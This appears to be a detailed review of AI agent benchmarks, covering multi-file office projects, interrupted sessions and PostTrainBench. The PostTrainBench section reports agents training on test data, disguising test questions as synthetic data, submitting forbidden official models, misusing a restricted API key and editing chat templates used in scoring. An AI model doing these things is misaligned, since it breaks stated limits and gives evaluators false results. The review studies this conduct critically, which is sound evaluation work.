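GLM 5.2 recorded the correct payment in the workbook's change note but left the old amount in the capital spending schedule, so the calculations still used a figure 5.9 million yuan too high. Someone who read the note would think the agent had made the correction. Checking that the files agree might not reveal the error, because a report that copied its figures from the schedule would match it.

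Opus 5 averaged 88.4 on the steps of this project, but its final package scored only 54.6.

In the audit project, the agents had to address a reviewer's objections, and all seven met the four criteria that directly concerned those objections. Only four passed the check that the change had reached the other affected documents, and only one passed the check that a reader could trace it across files. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary, for example, stated that nobody had verified that the audited records were complete, but its detailed workpaper still described the sample as complete.

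Agents make this kind of mistake in short assignments too. In *The Last Mile Is the File*, Wu and Wu (2026) asked three agents to make limited changes to existing office files. One agent changed a rule so that flights delayed by 15 minutes or more counted as late, but left a flight delayed by exactly 15 minutes marked as on time in the summary. In the 50 hardest tasks, each with a linked spreadsheet, presentation and document, the agents delivered files in usable formats 92% to 100% of the time, but never met all the requirements. The automatic checks, which no independent reviewers had validated, may have rejected some acceptable edits.

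An agent can therefore fail to apply a correction everywhere it is needed, even when someone else wrote the files and the session has just begun. This weakness, rather than the length of the project or the agent's own earlier errors, may cause some of the failures in *DeliverBench*. A single-task benchmark could test for it by giving the agent a set of linked files and one correction. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, finds that researchers have studied how agents revise a record far more than how they update everything derived from it.

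### A missing workbook rebuilt

Opus 5 recovered from a more serious failure in a fraud investigation with 14 subtasks. It scored zero on the second subtask because it didn't submit the required workbook of bank transactions. During the third, it noticed the file was missing and rebuilt it from data it had kept. The new workbook had 3,327 rows, and the references to it in later files worked again. The final package scored 84.1, the highest of any agent on this project.

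The zero for the second subtask stays in the step score despite the recovery. That score was 86.4 for this project and would have been 93.0 without the subtask. The final score covers only what the agent handed over, so an early mistake that the agent has fully repaired doesn't lower it. The gap between the two scores therefore tends to narrow when an agent repairs its mistakes and to widen when it fails to carry a correction through. Liu and colleagues don't count how often agents repaired their earlier work, so it's unclear whether such recoveries are common.

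The repaired package scored 88.8 for the quality of its files and 100 for consistency between them, but only 60 for handover, because it did not make clear what authorisation was still needed or the order in which to review and issue the report.

### Whether ability on single tasks adds up

To show that agents do a task worse within a project, we would need to know how well they do it alone. The step score doesn't measure this, because the agents did every subtask in sequence, using their own earlier files. If a mistake in the loan terms makes the financial model wrong, the step score falls too. Linking tasks could therefore make agents perform much worse without creating a gap between the step score and the final score.

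The gap also doesn't show that files got worse after the agent submitted them, because a file can be correct when submitted and out of date by the end if new information arrives. A poor subtask is also only one of up to 21 in the step average, but a file from it may carry much more weight in the final score.

Agents did better on the extra requirements for the whole package than on the individual files, which suggests that those requirements did not cause most of the loss. Before zeros for fatal faults, the agents' average scores ranged from 38.1 to 65.7 for file quality, from 50.9 to 73.0 for agreement between files, and from 56.1 to 74.3 for handover. The low scores for file quality could mean that the agents failed to keep their files up to date, or that the 1,150 criteria chosen for the final check were harder than the rest.

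Liu and colleagues could use the submissions they have already saved to compare the verdicts on the original and final versions for each of those 1,150 criteria. Criteria that went from met to unmet would show where work had been damaged or had become outdated.

Scoring rules alone can produce much larger gaps than those in *DeliverBench*. *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals* distinguishes compensatory scoring, where good results on one part make up for poor results on another, from conjunctive scoring, where a candidate must pass every part. Finley and colleagues applied both kinds of rule to the same work, and in healthcare, 62.4% of Opus 5.5's attempts met at least 90% of the criteria, but only 24.7% met all of them.

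Neither rule is right for every purpose. One of Finley and colleagues' finance tasks asks whether a new client's fund reports are ready to send. Someone has entered a share price quoted in South African cents as if it were in rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears as $26 million. The rubric has 20 criteria of equal weight. An agent could find the error, give the wrong advice about when to release the reports, and still score 95%. But under the stricter rule, an agent that made one minor slip would fail just like one that missed the error.

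People can also judge a package directly, without adding up criteria. In the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects, evaluators decide whether an agent's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the highest share of projects meeting this standard has risen from 2.5% at launch to 15.8%, achieved by Claude Fable 5. Judging the whole project is closer to how a client decides, but makes it harder to tell which part of the work was at fault.

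The evidence in *DeliverBench* supports the conclusion that a good average score over the steps doesn't guarantee a good package, because the package has to reflect everything the agent learned along the way. The paper's authors draw a stronger conclusion than this. We don't know how much worse the agents did each step because it belonged to a project.

### How far to trust the judge

*DeliverBench* uses GPT-5.6 Luna as its judge. To test it, experts assessed the final packages that GPT-5.6 Sol produced for three projects. They agreed with the judge on 446 of 478 decisions, or 93.31%. Agreement was 95.0% on consistency between files, 93.0% on file quality and 92.5% on handover.

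Experts don't always agree with each other either. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), which tests agents on software specifications, two human reviewers agreed on 89.6% of criteria. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had two groups of people label research reports and records of coding work, and the groups agreed on 90.4% of criteria. So the judge seems about as reliable as a second person on the packages that the experts checked.

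Raw agreement can be misleading when most verdicts are the same. If the judge and the experts each marked 90% of criteria as met, they would agree 82% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In that case, kappa would be 0.63, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. If they each marked two thirds of criteria as met, it would be 0.85. GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 54 and 78 on the three projects, so 0.85 is probably closer to the true value.

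Small errors on individual criteria matter more when one verdict can decide the whole score. In *VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), the judges agreed with human reviewers on 96.7% of individual items in professional analysis tasks, where an answer passes only if every item does. If disagreements were independent, a 12-item answer would have at least one about a third of the time. The weighted sum in *DeliverBench* reduces the effect of such errors, but wrongly finding a fatal fault would turn a reasonable score into zero. The experts checked neither of the two packages that scored zero.

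They also checked only one agent, whose model comes from the same family as the judge. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that judges tend to favour their own output and that of related models, even when a program can verify the criteria. On coding problems, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own output as that of unrelated models. But *Legal Research Bench* (2026) found no sign that judges were lenient towards models from their own provider, although each judge agreed least with human experts on those models.

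Such a bias would probably affect an agent's step and final scores similarly, so it is unlikely to explain the gap. But the experts checked only final packages, so the accuracy of the step scores is untested. A second judge would help, because a single judge can be consistent and still be wrong. In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), two judges assessed papers written by research agents. Each gave nearly the same verdicts when it repeated its assessments, but the two agreed on only 82.3% of rubric items.

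*MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of financial spreadsheets, uses a more demanding check. For each of 109 criteria, the task's author prepared one correct example and one with a deliberate error. The judge missed the error in 3.4% of its verdicts on the faulty examples and wrongly failed a correct example once in 327 verdicts. The same method would suit *DeliverBench*. A tester could put the old payment back into an otherwise correct spending schedule, leave the new amount in the change note, and check whether the judge detects the mismatch.

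## Several requests in one session

Other work in the same session can make an agent worse at a task even when none of it feeds into that task. *Switch-SWE* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) interrupted coding agents with other tasks from the same software project, each in its own copy of the code. The agents' success rate on the interrupted task fell by 11.5 percentage points on average. Errors carried over from the other tasks can't explain the drop, because work on those tasks did not change the scored code.

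An agent given several requests in one session can fail in different ways, which need different remedies. Suppose someone asks it to correct a travel claim and book a meeting room while it is still building a sales spreadsheet. The longer conversation may make the original instructions harder to find (crowded context). The agent may copy an amount from the travel claim into the spreadsheet (mixed-up details). It may spend its time on the meeting room and run out before finishing the spreadsheet (poor ordering), or never go back to the spreadsheet (a forgotten request).

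### Requests that rely on earlier ones

*C³-Bench* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an early attempt to measure such effects, tested 49 models on 1,024 items, three quarters of which were sequences of two to four requests. The best score was 55.34%.

Some requests need several tools that depend on each other. To make slides about popular films, for example, an agent has to get the film ranking before it can look up the details, and it needs those details and an empty presentation before it can add slides. The evaluation harness works out every valid order of calls and accepts any of them.

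Other requests leave out information that appears earlier in the conversation. For example, a user asks about the weather in New York and then says, "How about traffic conditions?" A request may omit the city, refer to it with a word such as "its", or depend on a city mentioned several turns earlier. The right type of response also changes between requests. It can be a single tool call, several calls, a question about a missing detail, or ordinary conversation. The sequences cover all 336 combinations of these four types over two to four requests.

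Yu and colleagues estimate that dependencies between tools lower accuracy by 28.7%, the average gap between tasks whose tool calls are independent and tasks in which one call needs another's result. GPT-4.1, for instance, scored 58.6% on independent calls, 25.0% on chains of calls and 20.2% on mixtures of the two. These are different tasks, so the dependent ones may be harder for other reasons. The test also seems to have included only 16 pure chains, since every score on them is a multiple of 6.25%. Because the dependencies lie within a single request, the figure is weak evidence of how well agents handle several.

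The estimated 11.0% loss from long-context dependencies also comes from comparing different tasks, some with the missing detail far back in the conversation and others with it hidden in other ways. Accuracy falls by an average of 10.1% with each further task in a sequence. Adding the two estimates together would count some of the loss twice, because distant details occur mainly in the third and fourth requests.

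In the tests of hidden information and changing responses, Yu and colleagues gave the model a correct history and scored only its last answer. This rules out errors carried over from earlier answers and any effect of the model seeing its own mistakes. They ran the same sequences with and without the record of earlier tool calls, which is close to a matched comparison. For each model, they compared how many answers went from right to wrong with how many went from wrong to right. For 68% of models, the balance got worse as the history contained more switches between kinds of response. Reasoning models were less sensitive to these switches. The models tested, which include o1 and Claude 3.7, date from early 2025 or before, so neither the scores nor the estimated drops in performance should be applied to current agents.

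### From 12 tasks to 46

In the Microsoft project *CORPGEN*, Jaye, Kumankumah and colleagues (2026) tested how agents perform as the number of tasks grows. They combined office tasks from OSWorld into one long prompt, with about 12 tasks at the lowest load and all 46 at the highest, and gave the agent up to six hours to complete them. They then repeated the test with CORPGEN, a scaffold that adds planning and memory to an existing agent.

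| Agent | 12 tasks | 46 tasks | 46 tasks, with CORPGEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| UFO2 | 8.3% | 4.3% | 8.7% |
| computer-use-preview | 16.7% | 8.7% | 16.3% |
| computer-use-preview, hierarchical version | 25.0% | 14.1% | 17.4% |

Jaye and colleagues call the decline "catastrophic", but it is based on very few tasks. Computer-use-preview completed two of 12 tasks (16.7%) and four of 46 (8.7%). Two successes in 12 are compatible with a true success rate from 2% to 48%. The two rates also come from different sets of tasks, and the 34 added tasks may be harder than the first 12.

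CORPGEN makes monthly and daily plans and chooses each action from them. It sends research and screen work to sub-agents with separate contexts, which return only their results. It saves plans and summaries, and compresses routine history once the context exceeds 4,000 tokens. These changes raised the completion rate by 3 to 8 percentage points with 46 tasks, but made no difference with 12.

The project's headline improvement, from 4.3% to 15.2%, comes from a different test, which used a separate session for each group of applications. UFO2 completed two of the 46 tasks. Planning, summaries and context management raised this to four, and extra planning tools added nothing. The total reached seven when the agent could also see demonstrations of previously successful tasks. Demonstrations might help just as much with a single task, so this last gain isn't evidence that the agent got better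 at handling several tasks in one session. The gain would mean even less if any of the demonstrations came from earlier attempts at the same tasks.

Jaye and colleagues attribute the decline to crowded context, mixed-up details, complex dependencies and the effort of repeatedly setting priorities. Adding tasks to the prompt can increase all four at once, so the experiment can't show which of them caused the decline.

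### Interrupting one task with others

*Switch-SWE* narrows down the causes further. Its 200 scored tasks come from 19 Python projects, and each consists of several requests based on the project's bug reports and code reviews. In one condition, the agent receives these requests one after another. In the second, requests from four other unfinished tasks come in between, so a typical session has 22 requests and returns to the scored task three times. Every message specifies which copy of the code to work in.

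The agent therefore can't choose a bad order or forget to return to the task, but it can still lose track of an earlier requirement or confuse one task with another. In one session, an agent added a later extension but didn't meet an earlier requirement. In another, it planned to collect its changes from all the copies, although it should have submitted only one.

All seven agents did worse with interruptions. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 53.5% to 41.5%, and the losses ranged from 6.0 points for GLM-5.3 to 15.0 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each agent tried each task once per condition, so the smallest loss amounts to 12 tasks and could be partly due to chance. Chang and colleagues chose the tasks partly by how agents had done on them in earlier runs, so the average loss might differ on a random selection.

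The researchers then added a module that sorted the conversation history by task and hid most of the history from tasks other than the current one. This raised DeepSeek's success rate with interruptions from 31.5% to 42.5%. Adding a short running record of each task's requirements and progress raised it to 47.0%, about the same as without interruptions. With the same two changes, GLM-5.3 rose from 43.0% to 46.5% and then to 48.5%, compared with 49.0% without interruptions. The requests and tests stayed the same, so this is good evidence that material from other tasks caused most of the loss. It doesn't show whether that material confused the agents or gave them too much to read, because hiding it fixes both problems.

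The number of items in a prompt may matter more than the prompt's length. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026), Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados gave models lists of easy items, such as film reviews, to classify and count. All the models had handled every item correctly on its own, but with 2,000 items in one prompt, they got the total right less than 20% of the time. Adding filler that more than doubled the length of each item made little difference when the number of items stayed the same.

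Part of the decline with more items would occur even if accuracy on each item stayed the same, because one wrong item usually makes an exact total wrong. The filler was also easy to ignore, because it repeated a few sentences about green grass and blue sky. A second bug report from the same project is much easier to confuse with the first. Replacing the interruptions in *Switch-SWE* with filler of the same length would show how much of the loss comes from that confusion.

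### Tasks that the agent never starts

A heavy load can also lower an agent's score without making any single piece of work worse. In *AOS-Bench*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 independent computing tasks over the course of an hour, on one machine with a four-hour limit. The five agents scored 13 to 23 points lower than when they did the same tasks one at a time. At most 1.3 points of this drop came from tasks that they completed normally. For four of the five agents, nearly all of the loss came from tasks that they never took on, didn't finish in time or finished only after exceeding the memory limit.

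DeepSeek V4 Pro worked on one task at a time, so it never attempted 48% of them, while Claude Opus 5 attempted them all. An agent's approach can also vary between runs. Kimi K3 was given the same 30 tasks three times and completed 30, then 6, then 30. In the run where it completed only 6, it also worked on one task at a time.

Good results didn't require elaborate planning. When a simple program made GLM-5.3 work on two tasks at a time, it scored within three points of its score when it managed the work itself. However, all the tasks were worth the same, none had its own deadline, and the agents had to take them in order of arrival, so the experiment tests whether an agent can keep up with the work but not whether it puts urgent tasks first. Some of the loss in score also comes from the shared machine and time limit, since each task had the whole machine to itself when the agents did them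 separately.

### Finding the requests first

An agent working in an office has to work out which tasks need doing. Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *AutoBuddy*, simulated a company in which agents first have to find an employee's outstanding tasks among emails, chats, calendar entries and files. The benchmark, AutoBuddy-Bench, has 120 tasks, such as updating sales contacts or reporting which computing jobs failed. The agent lists what it thinks the employee still has to do, then carries out each correctly identified task in a fresh session. The harness scores the changes the agent makes to the company's records, documents and messages, and gives zero for any task the agent missed.

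Over three runs each, 17 models averaged between 0.23 and 0.70 out of 1. The weakest, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed half the tasks, which accounted for 65% of its lost credit. Most models in the middle found the tasks but often stopped before acting. Five of them made the required kind of change, such as sending an email, for only 72% to 78% of the tasks they found. The five strongest models missed only three to nine tasks per run and lost credit mostly while doing the work. About half of their lost credit was in business systems such as invoicing and customer support, where they had to change exactly the right records.

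GPT-6.1 Sol didn't fit this pattern. It found 99% of the tasks, more than any other model, but ended 41% of its attempts with a question or a report that it was blocked. Each task gets only one session, so stopping to ask earns little or no credit, even when a real colleague might have replied within minutes.

These agents had few tasks to handle despite the number of messages. The 120 tasks are spread over 94 working days of 44 employees, or about 1.3 per day. The rest of the workspace is mostly old requests, other people's work and background material. The models missed tasks 907 times, and in 732 of those cases the model had listed something else for that day, so they usually overlooked or misread a request rather than failing to look.

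Some failures clearly came from mixing up or forgetting details. GPT-6 Luna received two requests about invoices on the same day. One was to send every unsent invoice of 1,500 or more, and the other was to send those that were past due. It treated them as conflicting versions of one rule, asked which applied and sent nothing. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly identified which computing jobs had failed, but it had left "by email" out of its own task description, so it sent the answer by chat and scored zero.

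Even one extra instruction can make a model worse at its main task. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), adding a formatting instruction to multiple-choice questions lowered a DeepSeek model's accuracy from 77.8% to 68.4%. AutoBuddy-Bench can't measure such a drop, because it never gives the agent the same task directly, without the surrounding messages. Its fresh sessions also limit how much one task can interfere with the next.

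### When earlier work helps

In *Switch-SWE*, agents lost an average of 8.1 points when an interruption concerned code in the same folder as the main task, compared with 14.9 when the code was elsewhere. The agents may have learned something useful from the nearby code, but the two groups contained different tasks, which could also explain the difference.

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the benefit more directly in *SWE Context Bench*. They gave coding agents 376 software repairs, with and without a summary, averaging 217 tokens, of an earlier attempt at a related repair. The researchers selected the relevant summaries themselves. All five agents completed more repairs with the summaries. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 19.7% to 23.4%, or 14 more repairs, and its average cost per repair fell from $0.67 to $0.55. Unfiltered or badly chosen history helped little and sometimes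 made results worse.

In at least 113 of the 376 pairs, the project's developers had fixed both problems with the same set of changes, so a summary of the earlier attempt could point almost directly to the solution. The gain may be smaller when the earlier work is less similar, or when the agent has to decide for itself which part of its history is relevant.

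## PostTrainBench and the rule against training on the test

Some of the summaries that helped agents in *SWE Context Bench* came close to giving away the solution. That risk is greater when an agent's job is to train another model for a well-known benchmark, because the questions are usually public and training on them is an easy way to raise the score. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents this job and forbade them to train on the test. The best agent raised the average score of four small models from 7.5% to 23.2%. A judge model flagged that agent for contamination 12 times in 84 runs.

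The contamination here is in the model the agent produces, regardless of what the agent itself was trained on. Cutting off the agent's internet access would prevent much of it, but the agent needs the internet to find training data, and the sites that host this data often host the benchmarks too.

### Ten hours to train a model

PostTrainBench tests whether an AI agent can post-train a language model. Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. This produces a base model, which has absorbed a lot of knowledge but often doesn't answer questions in a usable form. In post-training, developers teach the base model to follow instructions, use tools and work through problems.

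1. The evaluation harness gives the agent a base model and names a target benchmark.
2. The agent gets ten hours on one H100, a processor widely used to train AI models, and unrestricted internet access. It gets no training data or starter code.
3. The agent finds or writes training examples, trains the model and measures its progress with a script that the harness supplies. It can repeat this as often as time allows.
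4. It saves its best version of the model, called a checkpoint, in a set folder.
5. The harness scores the checkpoint on the target benchmark, and a judge model inspects the agent's code. If the judge finds a violation, the run receives the base model's score instead.

The agent must follow three main rules. It may not train on the benchmark's test questions or answers. It may not change the scoring script or the templates that format the questions. And it may only train and submit versions of the base model it was given, so it can't download the version that the model's maker post-trained. The instructions don't mention the judge or the penalty.

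PostTrainBench uses four base models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters: two sizes of Qwen3, SmolLM3 from Hugging Face, and Gemma 3 from Google. Pairing each model with each of the seven target benchmarks gives 28 combinations, and every combination starts from a fresh copy of the base model. Rank and colleagues ran the leading agents three times on each combination, or 84 runs per agent, and most of the others once.

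### An agent that filtered its own data

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Gemma 3 for HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions. The base model solved none of the first 20 problems it tried. The agent looked for public programming exercises and wrote a filter to remove any that defined a function with the same name as one in the test.

The agent first tried to train on about 203,000 examples, but the training timed out after nearly six hours, 38% of the way through. It then cut the data to 20,000 examples, and the model solved 28.7% of 150 test problems. A final round with 30,000 examples raised this to 37.3%. The whole run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees.

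The filter is good evidence that the agent understood the rule, but it would not have kept out every test problem. It listed just over 70 function names, probably fewer than half of those in HumanEval's 164 problems, and would miss a copied problem whose function had been renamed.

The agent recovered from its first mistake because the timeout was obvious and the scoring script showed whether the next attempt had worked. Agents in SWE-Milestone had no such feedback from the scoring tests. But the script also makes the final test less independent. Rank and colleagues call that test held-out, yet the agent measured its progress on 150 problems that make up most of HumanEval. An agent that trains five equally good versions and keeps the one that scores best on 150 problems could gain as much as four or five points by luck, without breaking any rule.

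### How the seven scores are combined

The harness averages an agent's scores on each benchmark over the four base models, then combines the seven averages with these weights:

Weight = [1 / (official score − base score)] / (sum of the same term over all seven benchmarks)

The official score is the score of the model makers' own post-trained versions. On function calling, the official score is 85.0% and the base score is 1.5%, a gap of 83.5 points. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the gap is only 27.5 points, so each point counts about three times as much as a point on function calling.

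Closing the whole gap on any one benchmark therefore adds the same amount, about 6.2 points, to the overall score. The seven gaps together make up the 43.6 points between the base models' 7.5% and the official models' 51.1%. Opus 4.6 scored 23.2%, so it closed 36% of the gap on average.

| Benchmark | Base models | Base models with examples | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
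| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| BFCL (function calling) | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 70.2% |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 9.5% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
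| Weighted average | 7.5% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

The second column of scores shows how the base models perform with a few solved examples in the prompt and no further training. The examples raise their average to 18.1%, so prompting alone achieves much of what the agents did. Opus 4.6 beat the prompted models by 5.1 points, but only because of function calling. If it had scored 1.7% on function calling, its overall score would have been below 18%.

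Many of the base models' failures are formatting failures. They score 8.5% on GPQA, where random guessing would score 25%, because they often don't answer in the required format. Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. Reaching 50% would probably take harder methods, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

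The agents rarely tried such methods. They all relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. Only Claude agents added reinforcement learning. Sonnet 4.6 did so in a third of its tasks, and Opus 4.6 in 3%. Chen, Yang and colleagues argue in *Agent^2 RL-Bench* that supervised fine-tuning alone gets strong results on existing benchmarks of this kind, and they built six tasks to test whether agents can set up reinforcement learning themselves.

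PostTrainBench doesn't clearly separate the leading agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 21.6%, GPT-5.2 21.4% and GPT-5.4 20.2%, and their scores varied by one to two and a half points between repetitions. Opus 4.6 scored highest, but it and the next two agents were each run only three times, so its lead over them could be chance. The scaffold made a much larger difference for some models: GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own scaffold and 7.7% in the open-source OpenCode.

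### The runs that the judge flagged

The agents had the rule about test data, and several restated it early in their work. One Claude agent noticed that the official version of Qwen3 was good at function calling, reread its instructions and went back to the base model. But after Rank and colleagues added a new group of agents, the judge raised 23 contamination flags against five of them.

Opus 4.6 received 12 of the 23 flags, eight of them on HumanEval. It had only 12 HumanEval runs, so if each flag stands for one run, the judge rejected two thirds of those runs. GPT 5.3-Codex had one substantive flag and Gemini 3.1 Pro had none. The remaining flags, about ten, went to three other agents, including Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5. The paper gives no separate totals for these three.

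Some agents trained on the test set. Others copied test questions into data they described as synthetic, or studied the test and wrote examples to match it. Opus 4.6 used a public dataset that contains problems derived from HumanEval. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted the maker's post-trained model and noted this in its code.

Rank and colleagues' figures only weakly support the link they see between capability and rule-breaking. They point out that the agent with the highest score also had the most flags, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with no flags. Kimi K2.5 scored only 10.3%, yet the judge flagged it on four benchmarks, and so in at least four of its 28 runs (14%). Opus 4.6 was flagged at the same rate across three times as many runs.

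Intent is also hard to establish. The public copy of the function-calling benchmark labels its test questions as training data, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max used them with three of the four base models without identifying them as test questions. Rank and colleagues class this as reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing the intended job, but it could equally be carelessness.

In another run, the same agent broke a rule it had acknowledged earlier. To score creative writing, the harness has to give the agent a key to OpenAI's models, and the instructions forbid using the key for anything else. About two and a half hours in, the agent noted that it could not use those models to generate training data. At around seven hours, after a series of failed attempts, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the restriction had dropped out of its context by then. If so, the agent failed in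 the same way as agents that lose an early requirement in a long coding session.

The penalty means an agent's score reflects both how well it trains models and how well it follows the rules. Opus 4.6 might have done well on HumanEval with clean data, but each flagged run is scored as if it had achieved nothing.

### What the judge could miss

The judge is an agent running GPT-5.1 Codex. It is told that the code is a student's work and must give two verdicts, one on the training data and one on the models used. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss violations or flag runs that broke no rules, but they don't report comparing its verdicts with those of human reviewers, so its error rates are unknown. Comments that agents left in their code confirm some of the flags. In one, the agent wrote that it was repeating the GPQA data many times to overfit to it.

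The judge examines the code written during the run, so violations that the code doesn't reveal are harder to find. For example, a script that downloads a large public dataset doesn't show whether the dataset includes problems from the test.

The judge's instructions are also least clear about doubtful cases. They class data as disallowed if nobody can tell whether it overlaps with the test, but they also tell the judge to report no contamination if the arguments against contamination are stronger. Agents may read the test questions as long as they don't train on them. Rank and colleagues count examples written to fix particular test failures as contamination, but the instructions don't mention this practice, and such examples need not share any wording with the test.

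The rule against training on the test doesn't cover tampering with the scoring. Gemini 3 Pro once changed the configuration of the model it was training so that the scoring script would use a different chat template, the fixed layout in which a model receives a conversation, and mentioned the change in its closing message. According to the changelog on PostTrainBench's website, the project reran the affected runs of five agents in March 2026 because agents had edited the chat template.

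A judge made by OpenAI might also be lenient towards OpenAI's agents, since judge models tend to favour their own family. The repeated violations found in GPT-5.1 Codex Max's runs are evidence against strong leniency, but a smaller bias could still make Claude look worse by comparison.

Testers could measure the misses by adding a few test questions to otherwise clean training data and counting how often the judge notices them. They would need to use both exact copies and reworded ones, because a judge that catches exact copies may miss reworded ones. They could measure false alarms by having people review a sample of both flagged and unflagged runs.

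### Later agents and changed conditions

Opus 4.7 took first place on the project's leaderboard in April 2026. That month the project also began to list "reprompted" entries, in which a person told the agent to continue whenever it stopped before the ten-hour limit. Many agents stop early. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically finished within two or three hours, and when Rank and colleagues tried a 20-hour limit, agents often stopped well before the tenth hour. Reprompting shows what an agent can do with the full time, but it no longer tests whether the agent keeps working on its own, so those scores aren't comparable with ordinary scores.

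*TrainExplorer* (2026) presents a method for automated post-training and compares it with newer general coding agents. On Qwen3-4B, the larger Qwen3 model, GPT-5.6 Sol reached a weighted average of 36.5% and Opus 4.8 reached 30.8%. These scores aren't comparable with the earlier 23.2%, because that figure averages four base models and Qwen3-4B is the strongest of the four when prompted with examples. Prompting Qwen3-4B this way gives about 29% with the same weighting of benchmarks, so GPT-5.6 Sol clearly improved on prompting and Opus 4.8 improved on it only slightly. The official version of Qwen3-4B scored 44.8%.

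Developers have also started to build scaffolds specifically for this benchmark. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several. For example, AutoTrainess breaks the job into explicit steps for planning, data preparation, training, evaluation and logging, while DataMaster records which data the agent has tried and shares findings between attempts. Higher scores from such scaffolds may partly reflect their fit to these 28 combinations. Testing the scaffolds on new base models and benchmarks the developers had not seen would show how much of the gain carries over.

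### Beating the official model at one thing

The best-known result in *PostTrainBench* is an exception to the general pattern. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma 3 to 89% on function calling, while Google's post-trained version scored 67%. An agent also trained SmolLM3 to 91%, compared with 84% for the official version. The SmolLM3 result is in one way more impressive, because Hugging Face had post-trained that model for tool use.

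The 89% score may be unreliable because it comes from the agent that often trained on this benchmark's test questions. That agent averaged only 30.8% on function calling, with a standard deviation of 50.8 points, which is what would result if a third of its runs scored about 89.5% and the rest stayed at the base models' 1.5%. The judge could have reset the low-scoring runs, or their training could have failed. The 89% run therefore probably passed the judge's inspection, and its value as evidence depends on whether the judge was right.

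But large gains on function calling don't seem to require cheating. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no flags on any benchmark, averaged 62.8% across the four base models. Newer results also support this. GPT-5.6 Sol trained Qwen3-4B to 93.5%, compared with 84.0% for the official version.

A third case is much weaker. An agent got Gemma 3 to 33% on GPQA, while the official version scored 31%. A two-point difference on 448 questions could easily be due to chance, and Rank and colleagues picked this case from a large number of runs.

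Function calling suits a short, focused effort. In the part of BFCL used here, the model receives a request and a description of a function, and must write a correct call. If a user asks for the weather in Lima and the function takes a city and a unit, the model must name the function and fill in both values exactly. The base models almost always fail at first, a program can check every answer, and public datasets of similar calls are easy to find. Creative writing shares only the low starting point. Opus 4.6 reached 7.8% on it, while the official models averaged 70.2%.

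The comparison with the official models is also uneven, because each side had an advantage. The official models' makers used thousands of hours of processor time, while the agent used ten. But Google had to produce one model that can chat, reason, write code, handle many languages and refuse dangerous requests, and the agent could sacrifice all of those abilities to improve function calling. Nobody tested the agent's 89% model on the other six benchmarks, so it may be worse at mathematics or medicine than its base model.

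Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench*, a short description of the benchmark, treats the overall score as a measure of "broad post-training competence". That is reasonable if it means that an agent can prepare models for several kinds of test, but misleading if it suggests that the agent can produce a broadly capable model. GPT-5.6 Sol's 36.5% is an average over seven versions of Qwen3-4B, each trained for one benchmark and tested only on that one, whereas the official 44.8% comes from a single model tested on all seven.

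Starting fresh for each combination has the same effect as the resets in other agent benchmarks. An agent that trains a model for health advice never has to preserve the function calling it taught earlier, because that skill is in a different checkpoint. A test of whether it could do so would have to require one model for all the targets.

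## Training one model for many tasks

Training a model for a new skill can damage an old one because both depend on the same weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. PostTrainBench avoids this risk by using a separate copy of the model for each target. In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one model for four skills in turn. Its score on a search benchmark ended at 33.5, compared with 49.9 for a model trained only to search. However, models trained on several skills at once have often matched models trained on only one.

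### Four skills in turn

Wang and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B-Base, a pre-trained model with 8 billion parameters. They trained it first in mathematics, then in using a search engine, then in customer service for an online shop, and finally in following precise instructions. The first and last stages used only reinforcement learning. The middle two began with supervised fine-tuning, because the base model couldn't call tools. For comparison, the researchers trained four specialist models, each from a fresh copy of the base model and in only one of the skills.

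| Model | Mathematics (AIME26) | Search (NQ) | Customer service (τ³-Retail) | Instructions (IF-Eval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.46 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
| Specialist in that skill | 25.83 | 49.9 | 33.2 | 86.2 |
| After mathematics | 25.83 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| After search | 23.33 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| After customer service | 6.04 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 |
| After instructions (final) | 10.21 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |
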